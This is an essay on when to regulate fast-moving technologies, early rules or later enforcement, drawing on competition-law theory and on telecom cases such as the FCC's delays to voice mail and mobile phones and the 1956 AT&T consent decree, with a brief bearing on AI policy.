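# Regulating fast-moving technologies early or late: evidence from telecoms and competition law, and its bearing on AI

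## The choice between early rules and later enforcement

Governments that face a new technology can impose duties or bans before anyone has shown harm (*ex ante* rules), or they can wait until harm appears and then investigate and correct particular conduct (*ex post* enforcement). Ex post enforcement usually relies on general law, such as competition law (antitrust law, in American usage). Most countries use both approaches. A drug company needs a permit before it can sell a new medicine, while a newspaper can print a story without permission but is liable afterwards if the story libels somebody.

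Legislators now face the choice between early rules and later enforcement for artificial intelligence (AI), with little evidence on how AI rules work in practice. There is more evidence from telecommunications and competition policy, where over several decades regulators delayed some products and let some firms grow unchecked. Economists later tried to estimate the losses caused by the timing of these decisions. Companies with a stake in the results paid for much of that research, and its findings conflict, so it helps to clarify the concepts before looking at the numbers.

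### When to act, and in what form

People who argue about "regulation versus enforcement" usually conflate two questions. One is about timing, whether the authority acts before or after the harm. The other is about form, whether it sets a general rule for a class of firms or decides about one firm at a time.

Merger review shows that when to intervene is a separate question from whether to apply general rules or judge case by case. In the United States, firms planning a large enough merger must notify the government before they close the deal, so control comes early, but officials judge each deal on its own facts. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2011), in *Ex ante or ex post competition policy?*, trace this arrangement to trouble enforcing the Clayton Act of 1914. The Act prohibited mergers that might substantially lessen competition, but the government struggled to get court orders in time, and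 the old market was hard to restore once two firms had combined their assets, so Congress added advance notification in 1976.

A general rule can also come late. For example, a regulator might cap the price of every local line after a telephone company has overcharged for ten years. So the complaint that early control is rigid may be a complaint about general rules, and it applies much less to merger review, which happens early but judges each case separately.

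Policy can move from early rules to later enforcement or the other way. The European Union once required firms to notify agreements with their competitors in advance, and replaced that system in 2003 with control after the fact. Its Digital Markets Act of 2022 went the opposite way, imposing a list of duties on very large platforms, which the Act calls gatekeepers. Bougette, Budzinski and Marty (2024), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post in Competition Law Enforcement*, describe that law as a marked shift from the European habit of checking mergers beforehand and other anticompetitive practices afterwards. They also point out that few instruments act only before or only after the harm. A fine for a cartel, for example, comes after the harm but also deters future cartels.

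"The cost of delay" has two meanings, with opposite implications for regulation. *Approval delay* keeps buyers from getting a product they would have liked until a regulator permits it. If the resulting loss is large, that counts against requiring permission. *Late intervention* lets a harm continue until authorities stop or correct it, so buyers keep overpaying or rivals go out of business in the meantime. A large loss of this kind counts in favour of acting sooner, and perhaps in advance. A company lobbying for faster permits and a competitor seeking an injunction can therefore both cite the cost of delay.

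### Two kinds of mistake

An authority that acts on poor information will make mistakes whether it acts early or late. It may restrain something harmless (a *false positive*) or fail to restrain something harmful (a *false negative*). The "error cost" approach compares legal rules by adding up the damage from both kinds of mistake and the expense of the legal process. According to Baker's *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* (2015), Richard Posner introduced this approach to law and economics in the 1970s, and Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick applied it to antitrust in 1979. The most commonly cited version appeared in 1984.

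Easterbrook (1984) argued in *The Limits of Antitrust* that wrongly condemning a business practice tends to do longer-lasting harm than wrongly tolerating one. Those who lose out from a successful practice sue before economists have worked out why it succeeded, and a judge who cannot see its benefit condemns it. The precedent then binds every other firm, and the benefit may be lost for good. If the judge instead tolerates a real monopoly, its high prices attract new competitors, which reduces the damage, though Easterbrook conceded that this might take a long time. He concluded that courts should lean towards tolerance, except against plain price-fixing, where he thought enforcement did good. *The Easterbrook Theorem*, a later article in the *Yale Law Journal*, makes the more defensible argument that markets need not correct themselves perfectly, as long as the prospect of entry limits the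 harm from wrongful tolerance more than anything limits the harm from wrongful condemnation.

Baker accepts this way of weighing errors, but he thinks Easterbrook's followers assume too readily that new competitors will end a monopoly and that bad precedents outlast market power. The antitrust record on precedents is mixed. The US Supreme Court dropped one strict rule, on the limits manufacturers may place on their dealers, after ten years, but a ban on manufacturers fixing retail prices lasted from 1911 to 2007. Monopolies can also be short-lived or last for most of a century. The whole argument therefore depends on whether a mistaken rule or a monopoly would last longer in a given industry, which is a question of fact.

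Baker also warns that counting court errors misses most of a rule's effects, good or bad, because they fall on people who never appear before a court. If a city punished parking by a fire hydrant so severely that nobody ever did it, there would be no trials, no wrongful convictions, and so no court errors to count. But the penalty would also deter a doctor rushing to save a life, who would drive on and look for another space.

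### What waiting buys

An analysis based only on error costs ignores what an authority could learn by waiting. The *option value of waiting* is what the authority gains by postponing a hard-to-reverse decision until it knows more. A small invented example shows how much depends on which decision is hard to reverse.

In a simple example, a rule costs 6 a year and completely prevents a harm that has a 0.1 probability of being real. Without the rule, a real harm does damage of 30 in the first year. By the end of that year, everybody knows whether the harm is real. Acting now costs 6 in the first year, while waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × 30 = 3. From the second year on, both policies have a rule if the harm is real and none if it is not, so their later costs are equal and waiting is better overall.

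| What changes | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the basic case | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 6 | Waiting |
| A real harm also does 60 of damage that nobody can undo | 0.1 × 90 = 9 | 6 | Acting |
| As above, and a needless rule stays for five more years | 9 | 6 + 0.9 × 30 = 33 | Waiting |

People tend to forget the last row. Nine times in ten the rule turns out to be unnecessary, and if it then stays in force for five years at 6 a year, it wastes another 30. A little under seven months is enough to wipe out the advantage of acting early. If the rule stays for the full five years, early action is worthwhile only if the probability of harm exceeds 0.3 or the permanent damage exceeds 300.

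Slow enforcement, by contrast, favours early rules. Suppose the damage is still permanent and the authority drops needless rules promptly, but it needs five years after the harm becomes clear to stop a harm of 30 a year. Each of those years costs 24 more than having the rule would, so waiting now costs 9 + 0.1 × 5 × 24 = 21, against 6 for acting. A fair comparison has to include both how fast an authority repeals its mistakes and how fast it wins its cases. Advocates of either timing tend to assume that the process they rely on works smoothly.

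This all assumes the figure of 0.1. For a technology that hardly anyone has used, one informed person might estimate 0.01 and another 0.4. At 0.4, acting is the better choice even if the rule lingers, by 24 to 36.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued that a technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the other half of his argument, that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed its design and use with little trouble, but could not have foreseen smog or lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but roads, suburbs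 and jobs had grown up around the car. This state is usually called *lock-in*, meaning that a design or a market position has become very costly to undo.

Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised governments to prefer decisions they can correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo its effects at little expense. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but leave out his remedies, such as keeping several technical options open or building many small units instead of a few huge ones.

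Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects to this advice because flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. If officials in 1908 could not imagine air pollution from cars, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy thinks that what people know about most technologies falls somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could predict far more about it than people in 1908 could about the petrol car.

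The historical record fits that middle view. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that governments coped rather well when a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, as when a new engine emits known pollutants. They also coped where knowledge was poor but control was strong, as in civil aviation, where competent organisations can build in layers of precaution. They did worse when scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm in products already on sale everywhere, as with the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, when the harm depended on how people chose to use a versatile product, or when one name covered a loose bundle of techniques, a category in which Parson includes AI. He recommends early controls that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn. He sorted the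 cases by his own judgement, and he admits that a few decades without a catastrophe prove little about rare catastrophes.

Lock-in increases the irreversible harm, set at 60 in the worked example, while making a rule adjustable shortens the five years it would stay in force if it proved unnecessary. However, legislators may not be able to write rules that adjust.

### Approval before or after the facts

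The worked example made the generous assumption that the truth would come out after a year whether or not the rule was in force. The older theory of option value, which Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and, separately, Claude Henry published in 1974, similarly assumed that information arrives while a decision-maker waits. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) drops this assumption. In its model, people learn the effects of an activity only if the activity goes ahead, so a regulator who blocks it never finds out whether that was right.

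In the model, a firm proposes something, such as a merger, whose effect on social welfare per period is θ. Nobody knows θ at the start, when the regulator either blocks the merger or allows it. If the merger goes ahead, everyone learns θ after one period, and the regulator can then order the firm to undo it at a cost of *k*. If the regulator lets it stand, the merger continues for a further stretch worth *n* periods.

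It is easiest to solve from the end. At the review, undoing the merger makes sense only if the future harm, −*n*θ, is larger than *k*. A mildly harmful merger therefore stays in place: the regulator regrets having allowed it and still leaves it alone. Knowing this, the regulator can work out at the start what to expect from allowing the merger and reviewing it later:

W = E[θ] + *n* · Pr(θ ≥ −*k*/*n*) · E[θ | θ ≥ −*k*/*n*] − *k* · Pr(θ < −*k*/*n*)

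The first term is the expected welfare effect of the trial period, the second is the value of continuing in the cases where the merger survives, and the third is the expected cost of undoing it in the others. If W is negative, the regulator should block the merger. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that W is negative only when the merger is harmful on average and undoing it would also cost more than a certain threshold.

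This example applies invented numbers to the simpler two-outcome version from their 2011 article. A merger does good worth 10 per period with probability 0.4 and harm of 10 per period with probability 0.6. On average it loses 2 per period, so an authority with only one decision to make would block it. If the authority can instead allow the merger and review it, and *n* is 4, the expected result is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × (−10 − *k*), or 14 − 0.6*k*, where *k* is the cost of undoing the merger. If *k* is 10, the result is +8, and the authority should allow the merger in order to learn, even though it is probably harmful. If *k* is 30, the result is −4, and the authority should block it. The expected result falls to zero when *k* is about 23.

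The threshold rises when the future after the review is longer or when outcomes are more spread out around the same average. In this model, greater uncertainty is therefore a reason to allow the activity, provided that it remains easy to undo. Bougette and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without equations. They argue that perfect knowledge would favour prevention, uncertainty favours acting on observed facts, and the risk of irreversible damage strengthens the case for prevention. They add that officials have their own interests and may strike deals that suit both them and the firms they oversee, which can undermine either approach. Formal models of AI pacing include many of the same factors.

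The possibility of later review also changes what firms do, in three ways.

- **Chilling.** A firm may never propose a merger that would be good on average, because it expects to keep the deal only in the cases where it earns little from it. A regulator may then do better by promising not to look again.
- **Discipline.** A merged firm that wants to pass the review may hold its prices down to show that the merger really did cut its costs.
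- **Manipulation.** A firm can raise *k* on purpose, for instance by knitting two businesses together so that separating them becomes expensive. This strengthens the case for deciding early.

All three reduce the number of observed reversals, so a country where authorities rarely undo mergers may have either a useless review power or a very effective one. Cosnita-Langlais and Tropeano (2019), in *Merger selection, evidence provision and the timing of merger control*, find another hidden effect in a separate model. In their model, the prospect of review after a merger deters the most anticompetitive deals, though it could improve or worsen the evidence firms provide.

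These theoretical results depend on the model's assumptions. In the model, one period is enough to learn everything, whereas real competition authorities may argue about a merger's effects for years. The regulator also counts the firm's profits and costs as part of welfare. If it cared only about consumers and the firm paid the whole cost of undoing the merger, blocking in advance would almost never be right. Ottaviani and Wickelgren report financial support from the Searle Center on Law, Regulation, and Economic Growth, and Wickelgren occasionally consults on antitrust cases. They suggest that a shift towards advance control in digital markets "might be sensible" to the extent that authorities have learned from past deals. *When to Step in*, a summary from Ottaviani's university, Bocconi, turned this tentative suggestion into advice to favour ex ante regulation in those markets.

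### How researchers measure the cost of timing

Theory cannot supply *k*, or the life of a mistaken rule, or the probability of harm. Estimating these requires retrospective studies, every one of which compares what happened with the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened under the other policy.

The crudest way to estimate a rule's effect is to compare prices before and after it. If a price falls from 50 to 40, this method attributes the whole drop of 10 to the rule, even though equipment may have been getting cheaper anyway. Researchers can correct for this by looking at places without the rule. If the price there fell from 50 to 44 over the same years, 6 of the 10 would have happened anyway, and the estimated effect drops to 4. This works only if prices in both sets of places would otherwise have moved together, which may not hold because governments often regulate where prices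 are high or investment is weak. Firms may also react when a government announces a rule, well before it takes effect, so the "before" prices may already reflect the rule. And if a company moves its investment from a regulated region to an unregulated one, the comparison counts the same money twice, as a loss in one place and a gain in the other.

When a whole country went without a product, there may be no good comparison group. Researchers then estimate demand and calculate the *consumer surplus*, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Suppose a million subscribers pay 20 a month for a new service. If demand follows a straight line and the keenest buyer would pay 60, the surplus is ½ × 40 × 1 million, or 20 million a month. If the keenest buyer would pay 100, it is 40 million. Researchers have not observed anyone paying those prices, so the estimate doubles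 because of an assumption about the demand curve. They also have to decide when the product would have gone on sale without the regulator. Engineers may not have been ready, or the company may have been in no hurry. Each extra year of delay attributed to the regulator adds another year's surplus to the estimated loss.

Easterbrook used share prices as a shortcut for judging mergers. Rivals' shares should rise if a merger creates a monopoly, because rivals can expect higher prices across the industry, and fall if it makes the merged firm more efficient. Studies from the early 1980s mostly found that rivals' shares fell, and he inferred that the government had been challenging good mergers. But rivals' shares would also fall if investors expected the merged firm to shut those rivals out of the market, which is a harm that competition law exists to prevent. A fall therefore doesn't show which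 of the two effects investors expected at the time.

The length of a study also affects its result. Firms start paying to comply with a new rule at once, but any new competitors it brings may take years to appear, so a study that ends after two years will tend to make the rule look bad. Deterrence may not show up at all, as with the drivers who stayed away from the hydrant. All these choices, including the comparison group and the closing date, require judgement, and a sponsor with money at stake can hire someone whose judgement suits it. A sponsored estimate may still be right, but there is good reason to check how much the result changes when someone else makes the choices.

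## Voice mail and mobile phones in the United States: the cost of waiting for permission

In 1981 AT&T, which then owned 22 local telephone companies, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to build voice mail into its local telephone service. Those companies did not start selling it until 1990. Mobile phones took even longer. The FCC opened an inquiry into radio frequencies for them in 1968, and the first commercial network opened in Chicago in late 1983. *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) estimated that the delays cost American consumers billions of dollars for voice mail and about $100 billion for mobile phones.

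### Two barriers to voice mail

AT&T wanted to run voice mail on the same exchanges that switched ordinary calls. The FCC had recently ruled that the company could sell such services only through a separate subsidiary, with its own officers, accounts, technicians and sales staff. AT&T asked for an exception, arguing that redesigning the system to comply would take three years and a lot of money, but the FCC refused.

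The FCC feared *cross-subsidy*. Regulators then set local telephone rates to cover a company's costs plus a fair return on its capital. Suppose a company spends $10 million on voice mail and books $4 million of it as ordinary exchange equipment. The regulator lets telephone rates rise to cover the $4 million, and the voice mail business appears to have cost only $6 million. Telephone subscribers, who have no other supplier, then pay for part of a product they may never use. An independent voice mail firm, which has to cover its whole cost itself, cannot match the telephone company's price. The FCC also worried that the company would give such rivals worse connections to its network.

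This worry had some basis. The FCC's *Computer III Remand Proceedings* (1990) describe an audit of NYNEX, the regional telephone company for New York and New England. The FCC tentatively concluded from the audit that NYNEX's purchasing affiliate had overcharged NYNEX's own telephone companies by $118.5 million between 1984 and 1988. NYNEX settled without any finding of wrongdoing. The affiliate was separately incorporated, which was part of what the FCC had demanded for voice mail. If the FCC was right, separate incorporation did not stop NYNEX from shifting costs onto its telephone companies.

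A second barrier came in 1982, when the court settlement that broke up AT&T barred its former local companies from "information services", including voice mail. The FCC changed its mind in 1986 and decided that accounting rules would be enough protection. By January 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Greene Studies Opening Huge 'Gateway' for Regional Phone Firms*, the FCC, the Justice Department and the companies had all long wanted the restrictions gone, and only the court was keeping them in place.

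Harold Greene (1988), the judge in charge of the settlement, let the companies into voice mail that March in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*. He found the risk to competition hard to judge. The misconduct proved at the AT&T trial had not involved this market, and about a tenth of households owned an answering machine, which would limit what anyone could charge for voice mail. He gave most weight to the customers who had no voice mail, because the systems needed a large investment up front and the existing suppliers therefore concentrated on big businesses. The California Public Utilities Commission (1988) dealt with a complaint from one of those suppliers, AMVOX, which said it already had 27 systems running in the state.

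Hausman gives two estimates of the length of the delay. His introduction counts from AT&T's first plans in the late 1970s and puts it at about ten years, while his history of the episode puts it at five to seven. At his central estimate of $1.27 billion a year, the difference between five years and ten is more than $6 billion. The last two years of the delay came after Greene's decision, and the companies may have used some of that time for their own preparations.

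### Indecision over mobile licences

The FCC held up mobile phones without refusing them outright, because it could not decide who should have the frequencies. AT&T had invented the cellular system, which reuses the same frequencies in many small areas, and argued that one operator per city would use them most efficiently. Would-be competitors wanted AT&T kept out because mobile phones might compete with its monopoly over fixed lines. The FCC favoured a single operator in 1974 and 1975, but in 1981 it finally settled on two per city, with one licence reserved for the local telephone company.

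The FCC then had to choose who would get the other license. It first tried comparative hearings, at which applicants argued over who had the best plan, and received 141 applications from firms outside the telephone business for the thirty largest markets alone. It pushed applicants to form partnerships, and for smaller markets it abandoned hearings and held lotteries. In most cities the telephone company's network opened a year or two before its rival's. In Boston and Washington, regulators made the first network wait until the second was ready.

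Hausman blames the FCC for a delay of seven to ten years, during which Scandinavia and Japan had mobile service using equipment that AT&T's laboratories had invented. Davis, in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, also counts more than a decade from the first proposals to a working service, but he attributes the delay to a mix of legal, regulatory and competitive pressures. Kwerel and Williams, in *Moving Toward a Market for Spectrum*, blame central planning of the airwaves. Their diagnosis affects what the episode can prove, because two networks cannot use the same frequency in the same place. Somebody had to allot frequencies, so letting everybody start at once was not an option. The realistic alternative to the FCC's procedure was a quicker way of allotting them, such as an auction.

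### Putting a price on the delays

Hausman's method starts from the *virtual price*, the price at which demand for a product would fall to zero. *New Products and Price Indices*, his 1998 summary, explains that a regulator who keeps a product off the market has in effect set its price at that level. The loss is the consumer surplus below that price, an area under the demand curve.

To estimate the demand curve, Hausman needed the *price elasticity*, the percentage by which subscriptions change when the price rises by one per cent. For voice mail he used yearly figures from 18 states between 1991 and 1994, and for mobile phones a confidential survey of operators in the 30 largest metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993. Companies tend to charge more where demand is strong, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Hausman corrected for this in the voice mail data by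 using prices in other states, which should reflect equipment costs rather than local demand. The correction roughly doubled the elasticity, from −0.82 to −1.61.

| | Voice mail | Mobile phones |
|---|---|---|
| Price elasticity (standard error) | −1.61 (0.52) | −0.51 (0.17) |
| Yearly gain to consumers, curved demand (standard error) | $1.27 billion (0.61) | $49.8 billion (22.6) |
| Yearly gain to consumers, straight-line demand (standard error) | $0.48 billion (0.16) | $24.2 billion (8.1) |

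The standard errors are large, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from under $0.1 billion to about $2.5 billion for voice mail and from about $5 billion to $94 billion for mobile phones. These intervals are valid only if the demand curve has the right shape, and that shape is a guess.

The curved version assumes the same elasticity at every price. Some demand therefore remains however high the price goes, so there is no finite virtual price. The area under the curve is finite only if the elasticity is greater than 1 in absolute value. The voice mail estimate meets this condition only after the correction. The mobile phone estimate does not meet it, so Hausman stopped that calculation at the 1985 price, the earliest in his industry data.

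The straight-line version is meant as a floor, and it is simple enough to redo by hand. Voice mail cost about $8 a month. A straight line through that point with an elasticity of −1.61 reaches zero demand at 8 + 8/1.61, or about $13, so the keenest customer gains $5 a month and the average customer half of that. With 16 million subscribers:

½ × ($13 − $8) × 16 million × 12 months = $480 million a year

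At the other end, Hausman supposed that the keenest customer would pay $25, roughly what a second telephone line cost, and got $2.1 billion.

His floor and his central estimate seem to describe different numbers of subscribers. Without income effects, which he shows to be small, his formula for the curved version reduces to yearly spending divided by 0.61. Sixteen million people paying $8 a month spend about $1.54 billion a year, which would make the gain $2.5 billion, not $1.27 billion. The 16 million is the figure for 1996, while the $1.27 billion refers to 1994, when there were presumably far fewer subscribers. For the same number of subscribers, the two methods differ by a factor of about five, so a floor to match the $1.27 billion would be nearer $240 million.

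The mobile figures contain a bigger mistake. Hausman gives a virtual price of $97 a month for the straight-line version, but objects that some operators were already charging $125, so he raises his lower bound from $24 billion to $31 billion. The average subscriber paid $49, however, and a triangle of height $97 − $49, over 42 million subscribers and twelve months, comes to only about $12 billion. Getting $24 billion requires a height of $97, so $97 must be the gap between the average price and the virtual price, which makes the virtual price about $146. Dividing $49 by the elasticity of 0.51 also gives a gap of about $96. Since $146 is already above $125, Hausman had no reason to raise the lower bound from $24 billion. The figure in the 1998 summary is only "over $25 billion" a year.

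All these figures describe the 1990s, but the delays happened earlier. For mobile phones, Hausman estimated what consumers lost in 1983, assuming that without the delay the service would have been running for ten years by then. The loss was $49.8 billion if demand was as it was in 1994, $33.5 billion if prices were 50 per cent higher, and $16.7 billion if demand was also half as large. He does not show how the losses for individual years add up to about $100 billion. Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley had earlier estimated the loss at about $85 billion, also assuming a ten-year delay.

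### The replies from Pakes and Rosston

Two economists commented on the paper when it came out. Ariel Pakes thought it should be a wake-up call for the FCC, which had no mechanism for making sure that new products arrived on time. He did not think much of the econometrics. With no observed prices near the top of the demand curve, the result rests largely on assumptions, and he had several complaints about Hausman's:

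- Hausman estimated demand for voice mail by itself, though its value depends mostly on how much better it is than an answering machine. He left the price of answering machines to a general time trend, which also picks up everything else that changed from year to year.
- An income elasticity near 5 cannot hold everywhere, because people growing richer would eventually spend more than their whole income on voice mail.
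- Prices in other states may reflect a nationwide surge of interest as well as the cost of equipment, in which case the correction is incomplete.
- The model has a single representative consumer, so it can't show who gained and who lost.

Even the lower-bound estimates hold only if the demand curve bends in the right direction, which Pakes noted nobody had shown. He believed them anyway because he could check them against common sense. He thought some customer surely valued voice mail at $5 a month more than they paid, and that the keenest business customer would obviously pay $100 a month for a mobile phone. The $24 billion estimate actually requires a customer who would pay $146, but that is not much more than the $125 people were already paying. He even suspected that $1 billion a year was too low for voice mail, since answering machines were worse in the 1980s and a telephone company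 selling voice mail would have had a reason to lower call prices.

Pakes's main objection was that Hausman had counted the losses from delay but not its possible benefits. Delay might have prevented a company selling both fixed and mobile service from raising the price of one to push customers towards the other. It might also have prevented a firm with an early start from becoming dominant and keeping prices higher for years, or a firm from sinking money into a network under rules that later changed. Pakes doubted that any of these benefits was large enough to matter much, partly because a regulator can still step in later. He also listed losses Hausman had left out, including the firms' own lost profits and the inventions that nobody pursued because earlier ones had been delayed.

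Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, gave an example of a benefit of the delay. The FCC would have licensed one operator per city if it had acted in the mid-1970s, but it ended up licensing two. Hausman's scenarios give a rough idea of what the second operator might have been worth. Raising the price by half reduces consumers' gains by $16.3 billion a year, so if a monopolist had charged that much more, consumers would have lost as much in about six years as they did from the whole $100 billion delay. Nobody knows whether a monopolist would have done so, and the FCC could have added a second licence later. Having two operators did not end concerns about competition either. GAO's *Concerns About Competition in the Cellular Telephone Service Industry* (1992) recommended that the FCC take further licensing action.

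Rosston also thought Hausman's 50 per cent allowance for higher costs was far too small. A mobile handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. AT&T's own expectations also suggest a slow start. Around the time of the breakup, it forecast about 1 million mobile subscribers for 1999, so it would have been unlikely to build a network for 40 million.

Rosston suggested that the FCC may have used permission for voice mail as a bargaining tool. The local companies were resisting rules that would open their networks to competitors, and withholding voice mail may have given them a reason to give way. He wrote that the gains from open networks might or might not exceed Hausman's entire estimate. Congress struck a similar bargain in 1996, when it made the local companies open their markets before they could sell long-distance calls. Hausman replied that consumers were the real pawns in such bargaining.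 Neither of them measured what such a bargain achieved. The FCC's stated reason in 1981 for withholding permission was concern about cross-subsidy.

Hausman also addressed cross-subsidy, putting the possible welfare loss at under $100,000, against a gain of more than $1 billion. The loss is so small because economists count only the calls and connections that people forgo, and hardly anybody gives up their telephone when the rate goes up a little. If 50 million households each pay $2 a year too much and nobody disconnects, the loss in this sense is zero, but the company has taken $100 million from its customers. Rosston raised this point about transfers. As a rough comparison, NYNEX's overcharge of $118.5 million in five years is about $24 million a year, and if all seven regional companies had done the same, the total would be $166 million a year. That is far more than $100,000 but still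 below the $240 million floor for voice mail. The $166 million leaves out whatever the auditors missed, and any harm to independent firms that could not match a subsidised price.

Both men had a stake in the argument. Hausman had testified for the local telephone companies in the FCC's proceeding on *unbundling*, and he used the two delays to attack the FCC's new unbundling rules. Rosston acknowledged that he was defending his employer.

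### Service launches in Indiana

People remember the delays to voice mail and mobile phones because those products succeeded. Counting every new service, large or small, avoids this selection bias. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* (Prieger, 2000) compares the services that a telephone company in Indiana introduced under rate-of-return regulation, the system that made cross-subsidy tempting, with those it introduced after the state moved to a lighter regime. It models separately how often the company created services and how long each waited for approval. Under the lighter rules, the company created services at three times the old rate, and the expected wait nearly disappeared. Prieger calculated that the company would have introduced twelve times as many services if the lighter regime had applied throughout.

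The tripling bears on the services that firms never propose, which Hausman could not measure. But the lighter regime changed how the company earned its profits as well as how it got approval, so faster approval can't explain the whole increase. The comparison also covers only one company in one state before and after the change, and telephone equipment was improving in the meantime. The company might have held services back until the new rules arrived. A count also gives a minor calling feature the same weight as voice mail, so twelve times as many services may not bring anywhere near twelve times the benefit.

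### A ban compared with a rule on conduct

Prior approval cost American consumers a great deal in both cases, even on the lowest estimates and even if half the delay had other causes. A customer who cannot buy a product loses the entire gain from it. A rule about how a company must behave once it is selling may raise the company's costs and its price, but people can still buy. On Hausman's figures, a 50 per cent higher price for voice mail would have cut consumers' yearly gain from $1.27 billion to about $1.0 billion. A conduct rule that raised the price by that much would have cost them about a fifth of what the ban did.

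In 1988 Greene replaced the ban with a rule forbidding the companies to discriminate against competing providers. He also rejected function-by-function approval of the companies' wider information services, calling it "a certain prescription for paralysis". The companies had about 16 million voice mail customers by 1996. Rivals also survived, at least in Kentucky, where the state's Public Service Commission found in 1993 that other telephone companies offered competing voice mail and that shops sold answering machines with similar features.

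Nobody has estimated what the conduct rules cost or how much abuse they prevented, so Hausman's multibillion-dollar estimate is not evidence against them. A dispute in Florida does show one being applied. In August 1990 independent answering services complained that Southern Bell was marketing its new voice mail unfairly and that the service did not work properly with their equipment. The Florida Public Service Commission declined to halt sales and ordered a quick hearing. Southern Bell agreed to sell only to households in the meantime, which left the rivals their business customers. The commission's *Order Accepting Proposed Settlement Agreement* (1990) ended the case on 21 December, a little over four months after the complaint.

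## The Bell System: limits on a monopoly before new markets formed

The separate-subsidiary rule that delayed voice mail was one of several limits that American authorities placed on AT&T between 1956 and 1984. AT&T headed the Bell System, a group that ran almost the whole telephone business. In 1956 it controlled 85 per cent of local telephone facilities and 98 per cent of long-distance ones (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*). Its local companies bought their equipment from the group's own manufacturer, Western Electric, which worked from designs by the group's research arm, Bell Laboratories. A rival that invented a better telephone might therefore find no buyers. Economists call it *foreclosure* when a firm uses its control of one market to shut competitors out of another.

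The authorities acted on AT&T's telephone business after decades of complaints. But some of the same measures were early for other industries, such as computing and data services, because they limited what AT&T could do there when those industries hardly existed.

### The 1956 consent decree

The Justice Department sued AT&T in January 1949, seeking to separate Western Electric from it, split Western Electric into three competing companies, make AT&T buy equipment through competitive bidding, and open up its patents. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Laboratories for military research, lobbied for AT&T and helped it get the case suspended during the Korean War. The Attorney General later invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". In early 1954, around the time of those talks, AT&T's shares rose about 11 per cent relative to those of other large companies,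 which suggests that investors expected a favourable outcome for AT&T.

The case ended in January 1956 with a *consent decree*, a settlement that a court enters as a binding order. It left the group intact. AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge, and later ones at reasonable rates. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. The decree was late action in a single case for telephone equipment, but its ban worked as an ex ante rule for one firm in computers and electronics, because the government had not accused AT&T of monopolising those industries.

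Watzinger and colleagues measured how much other inventors built on the free patents. A new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. They compared 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949 with other firms' patents from the same year and technology class that had as many citations by 1949. Until 1954 the two groups received citations at about the same rate. From 1955 to 1960 other companies cited each Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17 per cent more than the estimated 0.115 without the decree.

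Young and small firms, together with individual inventors, produced about 70 per cent of the increase. Their citations rose by 32 per cent, while those of larger and older firms rose by 6 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 per cent of sales, with lower rates for firms that offered patents in exchange, but start-ups usually had no patents to offer.

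The researchers estimate that the extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion. This is an upper limit because they assume that nobody would have made any of those inventions without the decree.

General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had exchange agreements with Bell, so the decree excluded them from the free licences. They and a fourth company with a similar arrangement accounted for 12 per cent of all citations to Bell patents. These four companies did not start citing Bell more, so a general surge of interest in its technology can't easily explain the result. They also benefited from the ban on Bell entering new industries, which suggests that the free licences mattered more than the ban. But they had less to fear from Bell than a start-up did, so the ban may still have encouraged smaller firms.

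Bell expected the decree and apparently delayed its pending patent applications so that it could still charge for the patents. Only patents published before 24 January 1956 became free, and from early 1955 Bell's applications took longer than comparable ones to reach publication.

About 42 per cent of the free patents had their main use in telephone and telegraph equipment, yet almost all the extra citations came from other industries. This seems to be because Bell still controlled the customers for telephone equipment. Its local companies went on buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. A witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was "rather a useless thing" without a market. In other industries, Bell supplied the technology but did not control the buyers. The data showed no sign of another possible explanation, that telephone research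 had run out of ideas.

They report a larger long-run effect, with 25 per cent more patent applications in the narrow fields where Bell had a free patent than in similar fields where it had none. This evidence is weaker because the gap began to open in 1953, before AT&T had offered its patents, and kept growing after the patents expired. Bell may have worked in fields that were about to boom anyway. Telephone equipment did gain on this measure, by 1.4 applications a year per field, compared with 2.7 elsewhere.

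Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip maker Intel, credited the 1949 lawsuit with allowing the independent semiconductor industry "to really get started". But the ban also kept AT&T, whose Bell Laboratories had invented the transistor, out of the computer business until the 1980s. Bell Laboratories kept growing but shifted its research towards telephones. Nobody has estimated what computers or software AT&T might otherwise have sold.

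### Carterfone

AT&T did not allow customers to attach other suppliers' equipment to its network. The Carterfone, a device that linked two-way radios to telephone lines, broke this rule, and in 1968 the FCC sided with its maker. Customers could now buy a telephone from another company and plug it in. The FCC acted long after AT&T's restriction had begun to do harm. It was deciding a dispute about one device, but the decision gave customers a general right that also covered later inventions.

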